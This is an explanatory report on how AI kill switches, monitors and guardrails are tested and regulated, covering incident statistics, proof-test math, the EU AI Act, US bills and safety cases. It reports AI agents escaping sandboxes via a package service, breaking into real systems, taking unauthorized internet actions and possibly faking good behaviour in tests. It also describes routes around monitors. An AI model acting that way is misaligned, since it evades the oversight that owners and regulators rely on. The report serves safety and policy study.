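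The break-in rate in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which runs are counted. Its first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), which is about 1 in 23,500. The company later found one more such run, and a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model neither a reason nor a way to attack anyone, so they were not demands. In the simulated exercise, where every run presented the temptation, the rate for Mythos 5 was 82 percent.

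Successful stops rarely make the news, because an agent blocked by a working sandbox just fails its task. Some are on record because investigators were reconstructing a larger failure. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet, though it then got out through Artifactory. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most replays from earlier points, so the company thinks the stop may have been luck.

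METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, The Decoder reported. To estimate coverage from such a log, companies would also have to record the times a mechanism worked and the times it activated falsely. Without those records, a collection of accidents like these also cannot show whether interactions cause more failures than simple defects do, because a search for accidents that involve an interaction finds only those that do.

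First accounts can also be wrong about the cause. In 1986, Soviet experts blamed Chernobyl's operators almost entirely and did not mention the defect in the rods, and the international advisory group largely accepted their explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have based such strong claims about their beliefs on what they wrote.

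Judgments about whether a test would have prevented an accident also benefit from hindsight. Before October 2023, a tester at Cruise would have had to pick, from a very long list of possible collisions, one in which another vehicle throws a pedestrian under the car. The engineers at Chernobyl did not have this problem, because they had measured the effect on the same reactor more than two years before the accident.

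## What laws and technical standards require to be tested

Chemical plants, carmakers and trading firms have had rules for years on testing their shutdown functions. Most rules written for AI are newer, and several are still bills or recommendations. Some AI rules only require a safety mechanism to exist, while others require testing the mechanism by itself or as part of the system it controls.

### Proof tests in industrial plants

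IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. A shutdown system may go unused for years, and in that time a valve can seize without anyone noticing. The standard therefore relies on periodic checks, called proof tests, to find hidden failures so that staff can repair them.

A short calculation shows how much the test interval matters. Suppose hidden failures arise at a rate of λ per year, and staff test the valve every T years. Right after a test the valve works. After t years, the chance that it has failed is about λt, as long as that number is small. An emergency can come at any moment between two tests, and on average it comes halfway through the interval, so:

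average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

IEC 61508 grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and level 3 requires the average probability of failing when needed to be below 0.001. For a valve with 0.02 undetected failures a year, that probability is 0.01 with yearly tests and about 0.0008 with monthly tests. On this measure alone, switching from yearly to monthly testing moves the valve from level 1 to level 3.

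The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden failure. If a monthly test finds only 90 percent of them, the other 10 percent accumulate until someone overhauls the valve. With an overhaul every ten years, the average becomes:

0.9 × 0.02 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 ≈ 0.011

That is slightly worse than one complete test a year. Fully closing a shutdown valve stops production, so many plant operators move the valve only part of the way between full tests. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close completely.

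A full proof test is only partly joint testing. Staff simulate a high pressure reading at the sensor and check whether the real valve closes. They don't bring the plant close to an explosion, so they learn little about whether closing the valve would be enough to prevent one.

### Why the formula does not fit software faults

The formula describes parts that wear out. A valve that worked in January may have corroded by June, and a successful test in June resets the estimated chance of failure. A software design fault in a kill switch, by contrast, is there from the first day and stays until someone changes the code. If the fault appears only when an agent has handed work to another agent, a company could test the switch on an idle agent every month for ten years and never find it. IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic failures and sets out development and verification methods instead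 of a failure rate, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels.

A software kill switch does undergo something like wear, though, because its surroundings change. Login details expire, staff leave, and engineers add servers that the stop command doesn't reach. Suppose a company makes 200 changes a year and one in 1,000 breaks the switch without anyone noticing. That gives 0.2 hidden failures a year, so the average probability of failure on demand would be about 0.1 with a yearly test and about 0.002 with a weekly one. Because changes cause these failures, a company would do better to test after each change than on a fixed schedule. The test also has to include the servers and accounts that changed, since a laboratory copy of the switch would still work.

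### Cars and trading algorithms

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, goes further toward joint testing. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. For the stricter grades, it highly recommends fault injection when engineers combine hardware with software, when they assemble the system and when they install it in the vehicle. A carmaker that omits a highly recommended method has to justify the methods it uses instead. Engineers therefore test a safety mechanism several times, each time with more of the real car in place.

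ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a corrupted message. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise even when every part is working, such as a vision system misjudging a scene. The Cruise robotaxi's mistaken pullover probably falls mostly under ISO 21448, because the software misread the collision without any reported hardware fault.

RTS 6, an EU regulation that has applied to algorithmic trading since 2018, contains an explicit kill switch rule. An investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty algorithm without stopping everything.

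The article on the kill function doesn't prescribe a test of its own, but other parts of RTS 6 surround it with tests:

- Before using a new or substantially updated algorithm, the firm tests it in an environment separate from live trading.
- The firm checks that its system works correctly with the trading venue's system.
- Once a year, the firm assesses and validates its trading systems, and stress-tests them with twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months.
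- The firm tests its business continuity arrangements every year. These have to allow it to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

The last requirement concerns what happens to the market after a firm uses its kill switch. Testing the cancel command alone cannot show this, because cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades. A firm can cancel all its open orders and still hold a large position that keeps losing money.

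### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit decisions, critical infrastructure and medical devices. People who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Providers must test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

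The Act requires tests to ensure that a system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including the stop button, though it has no separate section on testing the button. Read together, these provisions require a provider to stop the complete system and check that it reaches a safe state. A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. This is close to the view that engineers must retest the mechanism and the system together after a change. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance are exempt. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

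The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it has moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Those who sign it commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, and to evaluations that reflect how people will use the model, for instance by giving it similar tools. They must also update their reasoning about risk if a change to the model or its use seriously undermines it.

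The code thus favors testing guardrails together with the model behind them. It covers harmful capabilities and misuse in far more detail than it covers halting a model. A coding agent that isn't built for a high-risk use also falls outside the stop-button rule, so EU law sets stricter requirements for its guardrails than for its kill switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

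The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's text of July 13, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule requiring large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from producing output, end or suspend users' access, and shut the model down. The department would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

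Nothing in this text requires a company to test the capability or hold a drill. The first check that the bill requires comes after an emergency:

1. The department determines that a serious incident has occurred and orders the company to act.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating data, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department verifies this by an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

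The audit would be a real joint test, because investigators would check whether a particular model had stopped. But a company with a faulty switch might not discover the fault until the emergency. In the proof test formula, the test interval would be the time until the first order.

Other provisions affect how much anyone would learn before then. The department must publish standards for shutting down a model, but they are voluntary and not due for 180 days, three months after the rule itself. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This would encourage companies to look for defects, since they could fix them without penalty, but it also appears to excuse a company that first discovers a defect when it fails to carry out an emergency order.

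The remaining provision would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction or concealment from a monitor. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" would not count. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July break-in began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so the company might not have had to report it under the bill written in response. One could argue that this exemption wouldn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

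The department could fill some of these gaps. The rule could require periodic drills without any change to the bill, because a company is arguably not maintaining a capability that nobody has ever tried. It is uncertain whether the department would read "maintain" that way and whether a court would agree.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, places more emphasis on checking before an emergency but doesn't require a kill switch. Jay Obernolte sponsored it, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it had five original cosponsors from both parties.

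The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they use a third party to assess whether their safeguards work. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organization. That organization would report at least every six months on whether the company's monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models the company uses only internally.

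If a verifier determined that new information, new capabilities or material changes to a model had invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the bill would also require the verifier to report this within seven days. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial modification. These provisions are consistent with Terrosi and colleagues' finding that a monitor's coverage can fall when developers retrain the system it monitors. But the bill leaves the methods to regulations and the verifiers' own plans, so a verifier might test the safeguards by running them with the model or might only review the company's documents.

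The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. A developer would need a way to find and stop all of these models, but no provision requires it to build one or show in advance that it works.

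The bill's rules on reporting incidents are broader in one respect than those in the Kill Switch Act. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "loss of control" of a model, even if it happened during a test. The bill exempts tests only when a model deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. The July break-in would therefore plausibly have been reportable, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

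In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment provisions to the bill because of the break-in. Cosponsor Lori Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on November 19, but no new text had followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### California's "verified" protocols

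California's recommendations of November 18, 2026 come closest to requiring both a shutdown mechanism and a check of it before an emergency. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed", according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

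The governor's summary doesn't define "verified", so a verifier might only read a shutdown plan and confirm that it names someone responsible. Reading a plan would not have revealed the broken exit command in Anthropic's misconfigured exercise. A stricter verifier could order a shutdown without warning, then check outside services' logs for activity after the stop, as Lu recommends for AI agents.

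None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California has already passed laws that would supply the verifiers, one establishing a framework for independent verification organizations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors.

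Federal law could interfere with the plan. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for third-party audits and verification of catastrophic risks, but it doesn't list shutdown orders among the subjects closed to states. Under that text, California might keep the power to order a shutdown but lose the power to require an outside check that the shutdown works. Trahan's outline would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

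The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a mechanism exist? | What someone has to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Established standard | Where the risk analysis calls for one | The installed mechanism, at set intervals |
| ISO 26262 | Established standard | Where the risk analysis calls for one | The mechanism within the system and the vehicle |
| RTS 6 | In force | Yes, a kill function | Algorithms before use, and shutdown arrangements yearly |
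| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, a way to stop safely | The whole AI system, before sale |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Yes, safeguards | Safeguards together with the model, under attack |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in House committee | Yes, a shutdown capability | Nothing until after an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill under revision | Safeguards, but no kill switch | Adequacy of safeguards, by methods still to be set |
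| California's recommendations | Not yet a bill | Yes, a shutdown protocol | The protocol, by an undefined form of verification |

### Objections about burden and disruption

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face criticized the bill, and opponents called some of its requirements technically infeasible, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

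The objection is strong for models with public weights, which anyone can copy, but weaker for models that run only on machines the developer controls or rents, as Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids the problem of public weights by covering companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar connection. This makes the duty feasible but leaves publicly released models without a kill switch.

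Smaller companies also worry about the cost of compliance, and both federal bills address this with high thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only if the computing power used to develop a system would cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. If revenue is counted for each model rather than for a whole product line, a new model would be exempt at first because it had no revenue the year before. Homeland Security could correct this, since the bill lets the department update the definitions every year.

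Deciding how often to test is harder. Read literally, California's call for testing at every stage could mean an independent test every time a developer updates a system, which happens often. The EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act limit this burden by singling out substantial modifications. But someone has to decide which changes are substantial, and the driving experiments suggest this is hard to judge in advance, because more training of the same kind was enough to lower the monitor's coverage.

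Live drills could disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on the model. Plant operators have the same concern about testing shutdown valves, and their solution applies fairly well to AI. A developer could stop one model in one data center for ten minutes while traffic moves to an earlier version. This would test the command, the staff's permissions and the backup, with little harm to customers.

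Like partly closing a valve to test it, a partial drill can't reveal every failure. It wouldn't show whether every data center stops at once, or whether agents have left programs running elsewhere. As in the calculation with the 90 percent test, frequent partial drills do little about the failures they can't reveal, so a company would still need an occasional full drill. If a planned ten-minute shutdown would endanger a hospital, an emergency shutdown order would too, with less warning. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a governance blog, recommends that companies document what would break downstream, rehearse the decision on paper and then hold a live drill where feasible.

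The rehearsal on paper is useful because the decision to use the switch can go wrong even if the switch works. The AI Kill Switch Act sets some measurable triggers, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but it also includes a model's concealment of an "intention", which would be much harder for officials to establish. Under the bill, an order can follow only after the department determines that an incident has occurred. A drill that starts with pressing the button would leave out the time officials need to make that determination.

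## The cost of joint testing and its place in a safety case

Retesting a safety mechanism with every new version of an AI system takes time and money, and the tests can cause accidents. Published figures for the six main burdens of testing are in different units, so they give a sense of scale but can't be added together.

| Part of the cost | What it covers | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Copies of the tools, accounts and networks the AI will use | No general figure, because it depends on the system |
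| One-off tests of the mechanism | Checks or proofs of its code | 20 person-years for the seL4 proof, and probably far less today |
| Joint tests | Staged demands and attacks on the whole system | About 1,736 hours of attacks on one version of Claude's guardrail |
| Repeats after changes | The same tests on a new version | Up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
| False activations | Harmless runs, to see whether the mechanism stays quiet | Half of the 3,200 runs in one robot experiment were controls |
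| Risk from the tests | Accidents outside the test environment | Three break-ins to real systems, which Anthropic reported in July 2026 |

A test environment has to be realistic enough that the AI behaves as it would in use, and sealed well enough that the AI's mistakes do no damage outside. A simulated payment service might take one engineer a few days to build. A working copy of a company's network, with its accounts, schedules and restart software, could take a team months. Developers can reuse the environment for later releases, so most of this work is done only once. They need the one-off tests of the mechanism even if they test the AI and the mechanism separately, so the extra work is in running and repeating the joint tests.

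Anthropic repeatedly tests the classifiers that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, according to its February 2026 risk report. On average, more than 100 outsiders a month attack the classifiers under a standing program, which offers the $45,000 payments. The company generally also runs a dedicated bounty program before it deploys a significantly changed classifier. It should pay out less as the classifiers improve, because testers will find less to report.

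The tests themselves are risky, partly because testers often have to switch off one safeguard to measure another. The Claude models that broke into real systems were deliberately running without their cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident in its own testing when Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, took unauthorized actions on the live internet. More tests raise the chance of such an accident. If one round of testing in 500 caused one, a developer that ran 12 rounds a year would have about a 2.4 percent annual chance of an accident.

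### Repeating 370 demands

Engineers need 370 staged demands without a failure to support a claim of more than 99 percent coverage. They run those demands once if they believe that coverage does not depend on the model, but if they think that each of 12 releases a year could change it, they repeat them for every release, for a total of 4,440. At an hour of staff time per demand, the work grows from about ten weeks for one person to about two and a half years.

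The increase is smaller as a share of all testing, because engineers have to estimate the hazard rate again for every retrained model anyway. That estimate took 3,700 hours of operation in the same example, or 44,400 hours for 12 releases. If each staged demand takes an hour, repeating the demands for every release raises the year's total from 44,770 hours to 48,840, an increase of 9 percent. The percentage increase in cost would be much larger if each demand took a day of skilled work while the 3,700 hours ran unattended.

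Good mechanisms will also fail some of these tests. Suppose the true coverage is 99.9 percent, so the mechanism misses a tenth as often as the claim allows. The chance of 370 successes in a row is 0.999³⁷⁰, or 69 percent, so about four of the 12 releases would fail, and engineers would have to investigate each failure. A test that allows one failure needs 555 demands to support the same claim, and this mechanism would pass it 89 percent of the time. Testers have to choose between the two tests before they start, because the result supports a weaker claim if they extend a test only after seeing a failure.

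Developers can cut the total by giving some releases only a short check, for example of 30 demands.

| Policy for 12 releases | Demands per year |
|---|---|
| One full test, never repeated | 370 |
| Full test of 3 releases, short check of 9 | 1,380 |
| Full test of 6 releases, short check of 6 | 2,400 |
| Full test of every release | 4,440 |

A short check reveals a large loss of coverage but can miss a small one. If coverage had fallen to 90 percent, 30 demands would produce at least one miss 96 percent of the time. If it had fallen to 98 percent, which would mean twice as many misses as the claim allows, 30 demands would produce no misses 55 percent of the time. Engineers who skip the full test therefore need other evidence about that release.

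### What would justify skipping a full test

The best evidence is a proof that holds whatever the model requests, like Moon and Varshney's, because engineers then only have to recheck whether anything can bypass the verified layer.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes certifying the update instead. It defines an update method as safe if the method keeps a chosen property of the model within a set tolerance, whatever new data the developers use. A method that never changes the model meets this definition, so the difficulty is guaranteeing safety while letting the model learn. The certificate covers only the chosen property, so to skip a coverage test, engineers would need a property that describes the kinds of hazard a model creates. Such a property is hard to write down for a language model.

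A third possibility is a statistical method, described in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), that starts from the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with what an assessor can justify. Researchers showed in 2020 that this method can apply evidence from an old system to a new one if there is good reason to think the new one is "no worse". But for a monitored system, the new model must be no worse at each kind of hazard that the monitor handles badly. In the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor's coverage fell even though the network had become a better driver.

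Engineers could check this with fairly little work by running the old and new releases on the same few thousand tasks and sorting the hazards by kind. They could then repeat the full test if a new kind appeared or a difficult kind became more common. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how their surroundings will respond, calls the wider task "assurance renewal". Engineers work out which certificates, time limits, filter settings and test cases a change has invalidated, rather than treating a successful update as evidence that the system is still safe.

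Developers can settle part of this in advance. In the United States, makers of AI-enabled medical devices can write a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Mirto and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on these plans.

Reusing old results is also reasonable when an error could only make the developer more cautious. Anthropic's February report relies on a bioweapons planning trial that the company ran with Claude Opus 4 and did not repeat for the more capable Opus 4.6. After testing Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed enhanced safeguards, and a more capable model is unlikely to need fewer. This reasoning does not apply to a guardrail's coverage, which can fall as the model improves.

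### How a safety case works

A developer has to use these results to give a reason to believe that the system is safe to use. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition and distinguishes two types. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm. In a control case, which a guarded AI system normally needs, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm and argues that safeguards prevent it.

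The claims in a safety case are the statements that have to be true. The evidence is the test results, proofs and records, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claims. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if justified.

The developer also has to define the system. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI system" to mean one or more models combined with other parts, such as content filters. By that definition, replacing the model changes the system, even if the filter stays the same.

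Here is a short safety case for an invented AI agent that manages a customer database. A safety monitor blocks commands that would destroy records, and the developer has just replaced release 7 of the agent with release 8.

1. Top claim: with its monitor, release 8 destroys customer records less than once in 100,000 hours.
2. Release 8 attempts to destroy records less than once in 1,000 hours. Evidence: 3,700 hours of operation without an attempt.
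3. The monitor stops more than 99 percent of attempts by release 7. Evidence: it stopped all 370 that testers staged.
4. **The coverage measured with release 7 still holds for release 8.** Evidence: the monitor's code has not changed.
5. The monitor is active wherever the agent runs, and the agent cannot bypass it. Evidence: an audit of accounts and network connections.
6. Argument: multiplying the hazard rate by the share of attempts that the monitor misses gives the rate in the top claim.

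Step 4 is the weak one. Its evidence is about the monitor, but the claim is about the monitor and the agent together.

With joint evidence, the developer can delete step 4 and rewrite step 3. The monitor has now stopped all 370 attempts that testers staged with release 8 in a copy of the production system. This removes the assumption about the older release but adds two others. The copy must be no better protected than the real system, and release 8 must behave in the test as it would in use. The second is hard to support because testers usually have to tell an agent to misbehave, and it may do so differently from an agent that misbehaves without being told.

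Clymer and colleagues include versions of both claims in their worked example of a safety case, where the developer repairs gaps more often during the test than in use. They argue that this does not make the test overstate how well the safeguards work, because amateur attackers would gain little from more than three successful requests a day. To support the claim about the model's behavior, they cite evidence that language models did not appear able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. That evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, so a developer would need new evidence for newer models.

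### Published safety cases

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how developers and researchers make such arguments for AI. Clymer and colleagues wrote theirs for a hypothetical developer. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In its February report, Anthropic makes a case for its weapons classifiers but does not lay it out formally as claims and evidence.

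| Case | Main claim | Tests behind it | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical AI assistant | Safeguards keep the risk of misuse below a set threshold | Continuous attacks by paid testers, with account bans tested separately | A forecast that risk will cross the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals | Tests of stealth and of the model's awareness of its situation | Regular capability tests, but no stated period of validity |
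| Claude's weapons classifiers | The models' contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible" | Bounty programs and other outside attacks | A regular schedule, or a significantly more capable model |

The hypothetical developer saves money by testing bans separately. Clymer and colleagues say that, for a given set of identity checks, testers need to measure only once how long it takes to get around a ban. This is sensible because a new AI model does not change how hard it is to open an account, unless the attacker can use the model to open one.

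DeepMind's case is mainly about what the model cannot do, but it also relies on human oversight as a safety mechanism. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. This resembles step 4 in the database example, with a human workforce as the earlier system. Barrett and colleagues object that AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than people, and that many copies may fail in the same way. Severe harm also does not always require stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

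Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether the system in DeepMind's case included guardrails. Without that information, nobody can say whether a change to a guardrail would invalidate the case.

Anthropic supports its claim partly with the classifiers' record in use. Between May 2025 and the February report, the company learned of no public universal jailbreak for them. It did find some through its own testing programs, and fixing them took longer than it had hoped.

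But from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers were inactive on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August it raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. Attacks on the classifiers could not have revealed this gap, because the attacks took place where the classifiers were switched on. In the database example, this kind of failure would fall under step 5, which joint testing of the agent and monitor does not replace.

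Another correction came in April 2026, three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview. The company clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. A reader of the first version could have mistaken this component test for a joint test.

Outside reviewers can catch such problems, but they need time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a different part of Anthropic's February report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its "very low" rating there. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. A developer with monthly releases would bring out three new versions before such a review was finished.

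Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A retrained model of similar ability could create new kinds of demand without triggering a separate analysis. Incidents can also change a report's conclusions. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

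### Ways to contain the cost

Developers save the most with a mechanism, such as a fixed spending limit, that is so simple its coverage does not depend on the model. This works only if a simple rule can recognize the danger, as it can with a large payment but not with a persuasive lie in an email. The main objection is that simple rules shift work to people. A limit that blocks every large payment needs no new coverage test when the model changes, but staff must approve each legitimate one by hand. Proofs that take less work should let developers use somewhat more complicated rules.

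Enforced separation means putting the mechanism on equipment the AI cannot control and sending every action through it. Engineers can then limit most joint testing to a search for routes around it. This assumes they will find those routes before the AI does, but OpenAI's agents found a way out through the package service. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), the argument for such barriers is strongest when developers regularly attack them. The argument becomes much harder to maintain once models surpass people at software engineering and cybersecurity. The search for bypasses therefore has to get more thorough as models improve, so the separation saves less testing effort.

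Automation makes each repeat cheaper. If a program can stage and grade a demand for a few cents, the difference between 370 and 4,440 demands hardly matters. Qi and colleagues recommend regression packs, sets of past failures and incidents that every new version has to pass, even if only the agent's instructions, memory or tools have changed. But regression packs rely on future failures resembling past ones, and a new model may fail in a way that nobody has recorded. Strict tests also delay useful updates, so Qi and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for agents with powerful tools than for assistants that can only read. Keeping the safety case up to date is harder to automate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists the volume of live data and the lack of common standards among the obstacles.

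With a staged release, developers try a new version on a small share of real work and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This assumes that problems will appear early and that the first ones will be tolerable, which is doubtful when failures are rare. Suppose an agent creates a hazard once in 1,000 hours on average and the monitor's coverage has dropped to 95 percent, so one hazard gets through every 20,000 hours. If 100 agents run for a week, there is a 43 percent chance that none gets through. The developers would still expect to see about 17 hazards that week, which might be enough to notice that the kinds of hazard have changed.

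Developers can avoid real harm by starting in shadow mode, in which the new version receives copies of real requests but its actions have no effect. This works well for single answers but less well for long tasks, because the agent's second step depends on a first step that had no effect.

A developer can also limit a release by giving different users different safeguards, but this creates more combinations to test. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and gave Fable 5 extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A coverage figure for one form would not automatically apply to the other.

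Monitoring in use can provide joint evidence from real demands, which no test environment fully reproduces, but it depends on someone noticing the misses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this will happen, pointing out that Anthropic had not noticed its models' unintended internet access during tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review. On the contractor platforms, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used another Claude model to search them, and staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that had come from neither its own teams nor deliberate testing.

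It would take less work to test every route to the model once a day with a request that the guardrail should block. This would probably have exposed the inactive classifiers within a day, if the list of routes had included the contractor platforms. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February report.
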